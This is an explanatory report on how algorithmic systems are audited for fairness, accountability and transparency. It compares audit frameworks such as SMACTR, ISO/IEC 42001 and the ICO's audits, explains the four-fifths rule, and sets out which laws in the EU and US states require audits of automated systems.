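# Auditing algorithmic systems for fairness, accountability and transparency: frameworks, requirements and limits

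## What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit is an assessment of an automated system against stated expectations, carried out so that the people responsible for the system have to answer for the result. Auditors have examined tools that score job applicants, credit models, facial recognition software and social media feeds. In Australia, the competition regulator inspected the algorithms that ordered hotel listings on Trivago, a travel site that advertised itself as a way to find cheap rooms. The ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators. The Australian regulator took Trivago to court, and in 2022 a judge ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers.

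That case meets every part of the definition that Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI auditing* after surveying the field. They define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The assessors need only be operationally distinct from the engineers who built the system, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify as independent. The target must be a particular system, preferably one in real use. If a commercial product is closed, auditors can test an open-source component instead. Auditors of Proctorio, which monitors students during online exams, tested OpenCV, the public vision library it uses.

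The expectations are the audit criteria, which can range from a loose list of ethical principles to an exact numerical threshold. An auditor can test safety, accuracy or legality instead of fairness, either before a system goes live or years afterwards. The last part, accountability, means that the assessment should inform a judgement about the system, and that this judgement should have consequences. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues excluded many academic papers that study fairness in the abstract. They also excluded studies of models that researchers had trained only for the experiment, but still found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that qualified.

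Vaguely worded criteria can weaken an audit. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five published reports of such tests with the standard that governs them. All five could pass as compliant. But none used the errors observed to set limits on the software's use, although the standard's developers had intended this, and the reports lacked details that an outsider would need to verify their claims. Much of the trouble arose because the standard told laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, and a laboratory can consider something without testing it. Laboratories already cite their compliance to persuade judges that the software's output is reliable enough for a jury to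 hear.

Not everyone uses the word "audit" this strictly. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that a law may use it to mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. The British regulators use it for almost any assessment of an algorithmic system, including a check of governance paperwork. This loose usage is a problem because, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) points out, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a product "has been audited" without a clear understanding of what auditors do.

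It therefore helps to distinguish audits from three related practices. One is the *impact assessment*, a more open-ended inquiry into what a system may do to people and what trade-offs went into it. The organisation responsible for the system usually conducts it, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight*. An auditor instead compares the system's actual behaviour with expectations that someone has already written down. For example, an employer assessing the impact of a tool that scores video interviews might ask whether to judge applicants by video at all, and who would be disadvantaged by it. An auditor would check whether the tool scores deaf applicants as accurately as others.

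A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, used to compare systems. Auditors can use the score as evidence, but the score alone does not oblige anyone to explain anything. A *certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets a standard. An audit can supply the grounds for certification if a standard exists. When the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum surveyed the field in 2022, there was often no standard outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. Its members concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance.

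### First-, second- and third-party audits

Who conducts an audit largely determines what the auditor can see and has reason to say. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. Its staff may be able to read the code, inspect the training data and question the engineers before release, when changes are easier to make. But they also work for the company whose product they are criticising. Raji and colleagues point to reports that Facebook suppressed warnings from its own researchers about bias and misinformation. Internal auditors also tend to work from legal requirements and the company's own principles, so they put the concerns of customers and regulators first. For example, a firm that sells software to police forces will naturally attend to what officers need, which may differ from what residents of the areas they patrol want.

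A second-party auditor is a contractor or business partner of the organisation under audit (the auditee). Examples are a consultancy hired by a software company and a public authority testing a product it is buying. The contract can give the auditor access that outsiders lack, but it can also set the scope of the work and determine who controls the report. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed. Raji and colleagues see the episode as an example of how a company can distort even a consultant's work when it manages publication.

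Third-party auditors have no contract with the auditee. They include journalists, academics, advocacy groups and, in many cases, regulators. They choose their own targets and can publish findings the company would prefer to keep private, but for most of them this freedom comes with less access to the system. Unless they hold legal powers, as the Australian regulator did, they usually have black-box access, meaning that they see only a system's inputs and outputs. They rarely get white-box access, which includes the internal workings. They may also face retaliation from the company, attacks on their methods and, if they collect data from a website automatically, legal action.

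The label "third party" regularly causes confusion. *Outsider Oversight* follows an older convention, in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Its example is a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the company's human rights impact in Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit rules, uses the term only for organisations without a contractual relationship to the developer. The second usage is more informative because the contract shapes the auditor's access and incentives. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits by "independent" auditors, but the platforms hire and pay them. Birhane and colleagues therefore class these auditors as internal, and their contracts make them second-party auditors.

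### Fairness, transparency and accountability as things to check

Nearly every statement of AI principles mentions fairness, accountability and transparency, usually in terms so abstract that nobody could fail to meet them. An auditor has to turn these principles into specific questions that can be answered.

*Fairness*, in an audit, concerns how outcomes or errors differ between groups. An auditor can compare how often a lender approves women and men, or how often its model rejects women and men who would have repaid. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces the first idea to statistical parity (equal rates of positive predictions) and the second to equalised odds (equal rates of true and false positives). A system can satisfy one criterion and fail the other, so a claim to have tested for fairness means little unless the auditor names the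 measure and the groups.

*Transparency* concerns whether the right people can learn how the system works. Who those people are and what they need to know varies. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum gives the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. The managers need to know how accurate the system is and whether it could put them in breach of equality law, while customers want to know that it will not treat them unfairly. The developer, who built the system, usually knows more about it than the deployer, who uses it to make decisions, and the deployer knows more than the customer or the regulator. Publishing the source code would hardly help the customer. An auditor therefore checks transparency by picking a particular person and a particular piece of information, and finding out whether that person can get it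 and understand it.

In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a company's board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applying this definition to an automated system means checking which organisation must answer, to whom, whether that body can demand an explanation, and what it can do if the explanation is poor. A vague promise to "take responsibility for our AI" fails the second check because it doesn't say to whom the organisation must answer.

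Measurement is therefore only the first step. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) makes a similar point in discussing the survey by Birhane and colleagues: people who want accountability must also say why they are assessing the system and what they hope to achieve. The paper's example of an audit with consequences is the British data protection regulator's 2023 fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. The auditor there was also the forum, with the power to impose a penalty itself. A newspaper or a university can't fine anyone, so its findings have consequences only if a body with that power, or a public that can embarrass the company, acts on them. Often nobody does, and only a subset of the audits that Birhane and colleagues reviewed led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The rest still count as audits under the survey's definition, which requires only that an audit aim for accountability.

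### From paired testing to Gender Shades

The audit method was in use before the software it now tests. From the 1960s, American fair-housing groups sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same flat, with matching incomes and the same story. If the agent told one that the flat was available and the other that it was taken, race was the most likely explanation, and a pattern over many visits was hard to explain any other way. In 1977 the federal housing department ran such tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Economists ran similar tests on employers, often using written applications. In a study reported in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, assigning the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one reply for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding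 names about one for every 15.

Both experiments needed only control over the inputs and a record of the outcomes, not access to an employer's or a landlord's reasoning. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues recognised that the same method would suit online platforms, whose code was secret. Their paper, *Auditing Algorithms*, set out several designs, from reading a platform's code to running fake accounts and recruiting volunteers to share what they see. It also discussed obstacles, including terms of use that may forbid false accounts and automated data collection. The Wall Street Journal used fake accounts in its 2021 investigation of TikTok. Its reporters created 100 bots and had them watch videos to find out what the recommender system, the software that chooses each user's videos, would learn about them and show them next. The bots needed a viewing history because a feed responds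 to past behaviour, whereas a landlord decides on the spot.

The best-known early audit of a commercial AI product is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by skin type and sex, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's sex from their face. The products misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time. Testing by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would have understated the worst error rate. These figures are now out of date, since all three companies released versions within months that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The audit also exposed a gap in official testing. The US National Institute of Standards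 and Technology had evaluated face recognition for years without measuring demographic differences, as Raji and colleagues recount. When it did measure them, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors now apply two measures from hiring to other systems. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for the women it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

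Under the *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure may be putting the group at a disadvantage. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely. The impact ratio is also central to New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

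The four-fifths rule is a rough rule of thumb. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.8, but one more woman would raise it to 1.0 and one fewer would lower it to 0.6. If 9,000 of 10,000 men and 8,000 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.89, well above the threshold, although chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of a thousand people. Ferrara's general criticism is that comparing a single number with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The 1978 guidelines allowed for exceptions in both directions.

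The legal test of discrimination is separate from the rule and comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. People who share such a characteristic form a *protected group*. A claimant must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, reduces this to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) applies the question to software that scores résumés.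 Depending on whether the employer can answer yes, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.7 may be lawful and one at 0.85 may be unlawful.

The difference between the rule and the test began to matter in practice in December 2026, when the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its selection guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported. The statute remains in force, and applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained when the agency announced the plan that summer. Other federal agencies can still apply the guidelines. But employers lose an officially approved method for showing that a selection procedure is job-related, and it is unclear whether courts will continue to treat that method as persuasive.

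## Choosing an audit framework and what each asks of developers and auditors

An audit framework is a written procedure for carrying out an audit. Where no statute prescribes the method, auditors and auditees can choose a framework or combine several, and their choice largely determines what the audit can find. It helps to compare frameworks by what the auditor examines, what the developer must produce, what the auditor must do with it, and what counts as passing, which several well-known frameworks do not specify.

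### Auditing processes and auditing behaviour

A 2008 standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, covers audits of both software products and software processes, as Raji, Smart and colleagues note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). To audit a process, the auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks whether they followed the policies. To audit a product's behaviour, the auditor feeds inputs to the system, or collects its past decisions, and measures the results.

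A firm can pass a process audit even if its system would fail a behavioural audit. Suppose a lender's policy requires staff to test the credit model for bias every quarter and a committee to discuss the results. Staff find that the model rejects creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men, and the committee discusses this but keeps the model. An auditor who checks only whether everyone followed the policy will find nothing wrong. The crime laboratories that Jin and colleagues studied were in much the same position.

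Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness, because a result holds only for the version the auditor tested. If the developer retrains the model a month later and has no procedure for retesting it, the earlier result is of little use.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed the SMACTR framework for first-party audits of unreleased products. It is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The audit criteria are the company's own published AI principles, which the researchers chose because there was no agreed external standard. They illustrate the stages with two invented projects at a software consultancy. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other is a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

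During *scoping*, the auditors decide the purpose of the audit and barely examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and confirms in writing which principles it intends to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use. They should consult independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions. They also write a social impact assessment, which describes the harms the system might cause and how severe they would be. The worst outcome for the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas a poor screening tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family.

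In the *mapping* stage, the auditors find out who built what. They produce a map of the people involved, a contact list, a diagram of the development process and an overview of the engineering. They also review existing records and interview engineers and managers, because a choice of dataset that made sense to one team can cause problems when combined with another team's decisions. Some of these choices look technical but are value judgements, such as whether to accept more false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

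At the same stage, the auditors begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The list for the abuse-screening tool would include false alarms that overwhelm social workers and separate families who could have recovered. The list for the photo booth would include misreading customers' expressions, such as those of some people with autism or people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs.

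In *artifact collection*, the auditors gather the developer's technical records, using a checklist of documents that must exist before testing can start. These can include a *model card*, which describes how the developer built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, and a *datasheet*, which describes where a dataset came from and how it should be used. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the product team write it or write it themselves. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which is an obvious reason to test the camera on older customers.

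Auditors do most of the hands-on work during *testing*, when they design inputs to provoke the failures on their list. For the abuse-screening tool, they would run varied family profiles through the model and check whether it had learned to associate race or poverty with risk. They record the test results and chart each risk as high, middle or low, based on its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and update the risk analysis. They and the engineers write a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors collect all the documentation in a *design history file*, an idea from the medical device industry, and summarise it in a final report. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the automatic shutter off until a customer turns it on. The consultancy might delay the abuse-screening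 project or cancel it.

SMACTR has no pass mark. It doesn't specify, for example, how similar a classifier's performance must be across groups. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that ethical audits could develop something similar. Until a company sets such a level, its managers decide whether the product is good enough, and they have a commercial reason to release it. The researchers also warn that internal audits could turn into reputation management.

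### Linking people's interests to properties of the system

A company's principles may also leave out things that matter to the people its system affects. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, in *The algorithm audit* (2021), start from those people's rights and interests instead. They define an ethical audit as one that assesses a system's negative impact on stakeholders' rights and interests and identifies the features or situations that cause it. They describe their method as a sketch that needs further work.

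The auditor first describes who uses the system, for what purpose, whether a person reviews its outputs and how often the developer updates it. This context matters because the same algorithm can do well in one setting and badly in another. How a loan officer uses a risk score, for example, may do more harm than a statistical bias in the score. If a landlord's software automatically rejects applicants below a certain score, the auditor should find out how the cut-off was chosen and whether moving it slightly would affect some groups more than others.

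The method has three parts. The first is a list of everyone the system could affect and the interests it could threaten. For software that grades school essays, the list would include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor and society. The auditor splits a group if some of its members face particular risks. For example, among people who use digital passports, those who wear a hijab may need separate attention.

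Next, the auditor rates the system on 13 properties, which Brown and colleagues call metrics. They cover bias, effectiveness, transparency, security, and direct impacts such as the potential for abuse. Some are familiar statistical measures, such as accuracy, while others require judgement, such as whether people know that the system is in use. The rating can be a number or a category, but a written explanation is more informative.

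The last part, the *relevancy matrix*, connects the two lists. For each interest and property, the auditor judges how much poor performance on that property would threaten that interest. In the essay-grading example, openness about data collection is highly relevant to a student's interest in privacy, while bias in the grades has very little relevance. For the student's interest in avoiding discrimination, bias is highly relevant and openness about data collection has medium relevance, because the developer might use the students' essays to update the system and compound a bias.

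Each result therefore pairs the system's rating on a property with that property's relevance to an interest. Suppose the essay grader is unbiased but not transparent about data. The result for privacy is (low, high), a poor rating on a highly relevant property, so harm is likely. The result for discrimination is (low, medium), which is less urgent. Judging rating and relevance separately helps the auditor avoid counting one problem twice and lets others reuse part of the work. This works badly for direct impacts, because an auditor can hardly rate a system's potential for abuse without considering whom the abuse would hurt.

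The standard for passing depends on who is using the audit. A regulator would look for (low, high) pairs among the interests it has legal authority to protect. A company managing its own risks would want an explanation of every such pair, while a member of the public might oppose the system because of one. The main practical weakness is that the ratings lack standard scoring guides, which Brown and colleagues leave for later, so two auditors could rate the same system differently.

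### Assurance against fixed criteria

Three years later, the same three researchers helped write a much narrower proposal, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024). It follows the model of financial auditing, where investors rely on an accountant's opinion of a company's figures because they cannot check the figures themselves. An *assurance audit* would give regulators and the public a similar opinion on whether a system meets a particular law or standard. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, as they disclose.

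They call their version a *criterion audit*. The system must satisfy every criterion, and each criterion must be public, verifiable from evidence, and precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on it. Auditors need standard training and accreditation, and must either have no contract with the auditee or work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. At least some of the results must be public.

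In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditor checks tests that the auditee has already done instead of testing the system directly. This is cheaper for a company that has many algorithms and its own audit team. Lam and colleagues also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves lack the distance to judge them impartially, though they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

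The auditor begins with a questionnaire or interviews to establish what the system does and which parts the audit covers. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a provisional opinion, asking for more evidence if necessary. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching an engineer repeat a calculation or reading the messages in which staff discussed a risk. The published report shows whether the system met each criterion and gives the overall outcome and the auditor's opinion. A certificate then records a pass or a fail.

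As an example, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for the hiring tools that New York City's law covers. Eight concern disparate impact analysis, three governance and three risk assessment. The law requires only the disparate impact analysis. Under the criteria, the developer must say what it counts as a favourable outcome and justify the choice, because a tool may look fairer when judged by interview invitations than by job offers. The developer must also disclose any settings that a recruiter can change, explain the defaults, and show that a committee or named person is responsible for the risk of bias and has enough influence to change the product.

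The three groups of criteria overlap in practice. For example, an auditor doing the risk assessment might find that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of search results. That auditor should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because a calculation that counts every listed candidate as selected would miss the effect of ranking.

A tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 can still pass the audit if the developer justifies the disadvantage with evidence that the auditor judges adequate. A pass therefore means that the developer analysed its tool competently and has someone in charge of the problem. A job applicant who saw the certificate could easily think it means that the tool treats groups equally, which the audit doesn't establish.

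### The British regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits AI systems as part of enforcing UK data protection law. According to its audit guide, it checks whether an organisation has policies and procedures to protect the people whose data it uses, and whether staff follow them. The ICO and the organisation agree on the scope, which can include contracts, training, security, transparency, statistical accuracy, discrimination and human review of decisions. All audits are free and most are voluntary, but the ICO can compel an organisation to take part.

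The organisation sends in its policies, technical specifications, privacy notices and *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks that its use of personal data creates. The auditors then interview staff and watch them work. They may also analyse data and test whether safeguards work as intended. They give each area of the audit an assurance rating, and the organisation must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation. The ICO publishes only a summary, and it cautions that an inspection of three to five days cannot be conclusive.

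Organisations can use much of the same material to check themselves. The ICO's *New data protection audit framework launched* (2024) announced nine toolkits, one of them on AI, with forms for tracking compliance. The AI toolkit lists safeguards, the risk each one addresses and ways to implement it. In *Governance and accountability in AI*, for example, the ICO calls for a documented privacy framework endorsed by senior managers. In *Discrimination and bias*, it tells developers to test for discriminatory outputs before a system goes live, document the results and deal with any problems. It sets no numerical limit and lists choosing a fairness metric only as one of its "options to consider".

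The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports what its auditors found when they examined companies that provide software for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the grounds that it was "at least better than random".

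The auditors found these failings by reading documents and interviewing staff, but they used the companies' own tests to measure bias. Many of these tests used the four-fifths rule as a minimum. Some companies had guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the ICO judged too inaccurate to monitor bias.

Since those audits, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it easier for firms to make decisions without human involvement, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), which urged employers to review their safeguards. *Recruitment rewired* sets out what the ICO now expects of employers. A developer working from the 2024 toolkit should check it against both.

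### Public-sector and standards-based frameworks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each contains questions for the organisation and procedures for the auditor, so an auditor can use the framework almost as a manual. However, it leaves the agency to define acceptable performance.

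The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, mainly for organisations managing their own risks. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The measure function includes testing a system's behaviour, including for harmful bias. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk or certify anyone for following it. Lam and colleagues cite both American frameworks to support their own governance criteria.

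ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is designed for certification. It specifies an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. An outside body audits the system and can issue a certificate. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying bodies, including the competence of their auditors. The certificate applies to the management system, so a customer who wants to know whether a product works equally well for men and women has to ask for test results as well.

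IEEE 7003-2024 deals specifically with bias. Developers who follow it keep a *bias profile*, a record of how they considered bias throughout the system's life, including whom the system affects and how well the data represent them. The standard describes how to make and document these decisions but does not set a single fairness threshold for all systems.

### One CV-screening tool under two frameworks

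Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The software marks down gaps in employment, which hurts women who have taken time off to raise children. The company also trains the software on the CVs of all its customers' applicants, without telling the applicants.

ICO auditors would very probably discover the undisclosed training, because they would ask for the privacy notice, the customer contracts and the impact assessment, and see that applicants had no way of knowing about it. They would also ask whether the company is a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a *processor*, which follows a customer's instructions. In its recruitment audits, the ICO found that several companies had wrongly described themselves as processors. This company is a controller, at least for the training, because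 it uses the CVs to develop its own product.

They would have more trouble finding the penalty for career gaps. The company shows them a written test procedure and its latest result, a correctly calculated impact ratio of 0.85 for women. Most of the women in the data have no long gap, so the overall figure doesn't show the effect on those who do. The auditors might ask whether the company had looked at differences within groups, since the ICO's toolkit suggests considering them, but they would have no result to review if nobody had tested for career gaps.

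The company's own auditors, following SMACTR, would have a better chance of finding a penalty for career gaps. If they consulted parents returning to work during scoping, someone would probably mention career gaps, and the auditors would add them to the list of possible failures. In testing, they could write 200 pairs of CVs that were identical except for a two-year gap, much as fair-housing groups once sent out matched pairs of testers. Suppose the CVs with gaps scored eight points lower on average. An applicant who would have scored 75 without a gap would then typically score 67 and miss the interview.

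Yet the same auditors might overlook the training data, because they judge the product against the company's principles. If the privacy principle requires only that data be kept secure, using applicants' CVs for training does not breach it. The managers could also decide that a difference of eight points was acceptable, and no one outside the company would know. An audit before launch also could not show what would happen if the employer later raised the cut-off to 85.

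### Who decides what is fair

All these frameworks require somebody to decide what a fair result would be. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, argue that no universal method can settle this. They use the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between *matters of fact*, which an investigation can resolve, and *matters of concern*, where people disagree about what the question is. For example, tossing a coin many times can show whether it lands heads half the time, but not whether a coin toss should decide a person's future.

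On this view, an audit against fixed criteria works well if the people affected agree on the system's purpose and the standard for judging it. If they disagree, the auditor proceeds as though they agreed, and the company can cite a passing result to dismiss their objections. ShotSpotter, which sells gunfire-detecting microphones to police forces, offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential review of its source code but not its data. The company wanted to reassure the public about how little the microphones recorded. Critics also worried about which neighbourhoods had the microphones and how many police the alerts would send there, which they could not learn from the source code.

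Their most instructive case is Pymetrics, which screens job candidates with psychological games by comparing each candidate's play with that of the client's existing employees. In 2021 the computer scientist Christo Wilson and his team published an audit they had done under contract with the company. They inspected the source code and confirmed that the company's own bias checks applied the four-fifths rule correctly. Pymetrics passed and later advertised the result.

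But the audit did not consider whether the games were a reasonable way to choose employees. It also did not examine combinations of characteristics, so it could have missed a disadvantage that affected Black women but not Black men or white women. Wilson's team defended this omission by saying that the relevant US regulators did not recognise such combinations. Geiger and colleagues reply that New York City, San Francisco and Canada explicitly prohibit this kind of discrimination, and that federal courts have disagreed about it.

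There is still a good case for fixed criteria. Lam and colleagues, who were not responding to Geiger's paper, argue that a precise and narrow scope lets people measure how well an audit was done and compare it with others. They also describe *opinion shopping*, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. If every auditor can choose the questions, a company can hire one who asks easy questions, and readers of the report will have trouble noticing.

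The Pymetrics case gives some support to both arguments. Critics could say exactly what the audit had left out because Wilson's team had published its contract and scope. With vaguer criteria, they would have had less to object to. But the auditors and the company had negotiated those criteria between themselves. It is therefore better to keep the criteria fixed during an audit, but to let the people affected help write them and to revise them when someone raises a serious objection. This would not end disagreement about fairness. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that experts differ on its definition and that companies may try to shape the standards in their own interests.

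### Comparing the frameworks

A developer with an unreleased product would gain most from SMACTR, because its auditors can run tests while the design is still easy to change. A buyer comparing several products needs the same criteria and measurements for each, which an assurance audit can provide. For an organisation that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the most useful addition is a direct test of the system it uses.

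| Framework | What the auditor examines | What the developer produces | What the auditor does | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR (Raji and colleagues) | Process and behaviour, before launch | Requirements, principles, model and data records | Reviews risks, interviews staff, tests the system | No fixed mark; managers decide |
| Ethical audit (Brown and colleagues) | Behaviour in its social context | Information on design, data and use | Rates 13 properties and their relevance to people's interests | Depends on the user; (low, high) pairs signal harm |
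| Criterion audit (Lam and colleagues) | The developer's tests and, for hiring tools, its governance | Evidence for each criterion | Verifies the evidence and gives an opinion | Every criterion met |
| ICO audit (ICO) | Mainly process, under data protection law | Policies, impact assessment, technical records | Reads documents, interviews staff, may test safeguards | No single pass; a rating for each area |
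| GAO framework (2021) | Process and performance | Records of governance, data, performance and monitoring | Follows set questions and procedures | No universal threshold |
| NIST framework (2023) | Risk management, including tests of behaviour | Risk records and test results | No prescribed outside audit | No pass or certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Process | Evidence of a working management system | Audits the system under ISO/IEC 42006 | Conformity with the standard's requirements |
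| IEEE 7003-2024 | Process for handling bias | Bias profile | Can check the profile against the standard | No universal fairness threshold |

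## Finding out which audits the law requires

As of December 2026, few laws require organisations to let outsiders audit their automated systems. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the largest AI developers from 2028. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. Elsewhere, legislators have mostly told organisations to assess themselves or to notify the people affected.

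| Law | Who must comply | Who does the assessment | Against what | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | An auditor the platform hires | The act's duties, including assessing systemic risks | At least yearly | Regulators in full; the public with redactions |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses, from 2 December 2027 | Developers of systems for hiring, lending and similar decisions | The developer | Requirements on data, bias, accuracy and human oversight | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Authorities on request; the public sees a database entry |
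| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions | Nobody | Duties of notice, correction and human review | Notices for each decision | The person affected receives the notices |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, from 2028 and 2029 | Auditors | A registered auditor, if a company commissions an audit | State law | No set interval | The auditee |
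| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from 1 January 2028 | Developers of the largest AI models with yearly revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | The act's safety duties | Yearly | State officials and the public, both with redactions |

The Illinois law concerns safety, and an auditor could complete the audit without comparing groups of people. Colorado's law concerns decisions about individuals and replaced a statute against algorithmic discrimination. Both European laws cover discrimination as well as safety. Auditors in California could examine either safety or discrimination, depending on which state law a company wants to show it obeys.

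All the outside auditors in the table are second-party auditors, although legislators describe them as "independent" or "third party".

### The largest online platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Each provider must pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the provider has met its duties under the act and kept any promises it made under official codes of conduct. Some duties are specific, such as offering at least one version of a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The broadest duty is in Article 34, which requires providers to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, children and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

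The act limits conflicts of interest. An auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell them in the 12 months after it. The same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions.

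In October 2023 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation, which sets detailed rules under the act on how to carry out these audits. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", a phrase from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence.

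This standard is loose in practice. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the Commission set no minimum sample, number of tests or acceptable error rate, so the auditor largely decides how much is enough. The platform also influences the criteria, because it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise these benchmarks but has few official ones to use instead. The law states the platform's duties in general terms: Article 34 requires it to assess its risks "diligently", and Article 35 requires countermeasures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

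Suppose a platform examines whether its software shows advertisements for well-paid jobs to men more often than to women, and wrongly concludes that it does not. One auditor might read the analysis and the minutes and conclude that the platform was diligent. Another might set up matched accounts for men and women and count the advertisements each received. The regulation leaves room for both approaches, but the auditor who only reads the paperwork would probably miss the error.

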